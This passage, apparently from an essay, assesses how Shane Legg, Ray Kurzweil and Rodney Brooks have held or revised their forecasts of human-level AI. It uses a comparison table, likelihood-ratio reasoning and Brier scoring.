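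None of these results is much evidence for or against Brooks's predictions for robots. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis is about as likely whether or not a robot can get an elderly person safely out of bed by 2028, so it gives him no reason to move that date. The results do count against his 2018 view that machines would be only as smart as a mouse by 2029, unless "smart" means something other than cognitive ability.

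### How the three forecasters do

| Test | Legg | Kurzweil | Brooks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the claim stay the same? | Yes, if he always meant minimal AGI | Same year, but the Turing test and all cognitive tasks are different targets | Broadly, but his target includes consciousness |
| Is there a probability? | Yes, for several dates | Only the one his bet implies | Only for 2200, his answer to Ford's question about a 50% chance |
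| Did the checkpoints happen? | Late and only partly | Mostly not by 2019 | Robots and cars were even slower than he expected |
| Did the reasoning hold up? | Mixed: right about learning, wrong about computing power | Right about the driving force, wrong about its price | Good for deployment, weaker for AI research |
| How does he treat his errors? | Little public scoring | Too generously | Scores himself every year, sometimes generously |

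Legg has the best case for holding his forecast. He gave probabilities from the start, and his curve was wide enough that years without AGI should have moved it only slowly. To justify saying "50% by 2028" in 2026, he needed evidence with a combined likelihood ratio of about 3 on the narrower version of his curve, or nearly 7 on the wider one. Suppose a research speed-up like the one METR found had a 40% chance of happening by now if AGI was coming by 2028, and a 10% chance if it was not. The speed-up alone would then supply a ratio of 4. His case was weaker at the start of 2020, when he had just missed his checkpoint and the best evidence for his date did not yet exist.

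Kurzweil's 2029 date is also reasonable today, but mostly because of evidence he did not predict. By his own schedule, he should have switched to a later date in about 2019, and then to an earlier one once it was clear how much companies would spend on computing.

Brooks was right to hold his forecasts about robots and cars, and he has done more than Legg or Kurzweil to let other people check his work. But he should have revised his view of human-level cognitive ability. Suppose a sceptic in 2018 gave a 2% chance that machines would match people at cognitive work by 2035. Evidence with a combined likelihood ratio of 10 should have raised that to about 17%. She would still think it unlikely, but she could no longer reasonably dismiss it.

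Kurzweil and Brooks share a weakness in how they handle disagreement. Kurzweil attributes later dates to "engineer's pessimism", a habit of expecting progress to be linear, while Brooks attributes earlier dates to a wish to live in special times. Either may be right about some of his critics. But both explanations could be used against any critic, however good the argument, so they don't meet Christensen's requirement for an independent reason to discount someone.

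Nobody can yet judge whether the dates are right, and we will learn little about Legg's skill as a forecaster from the outcome of his. On the 0-to-2 version of the Brier score used here, his 50% forecast scores 0.5 whether or not AGI arrives by the end of 2028. His wider distribution can score better or worse, but it will still be one forecast about one event. Kurzweil takes a greater risk, because his claim will be false if 2029 ends without a machine that meets his definition. His bet with Kapor will have to be judged separately.

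The arrival of human-level AI by the end of 2028 would also be much stronger evidence for the early forecast than its absence would be for the late one. Brooks gave no probability for 2028, but if his was 1%, and he and Legg meant the same thing by human-level AI, its arrival by then would favour Legg's forecast by 50 to 1, while its absence would favour Brooks's by only about 2 to 1.
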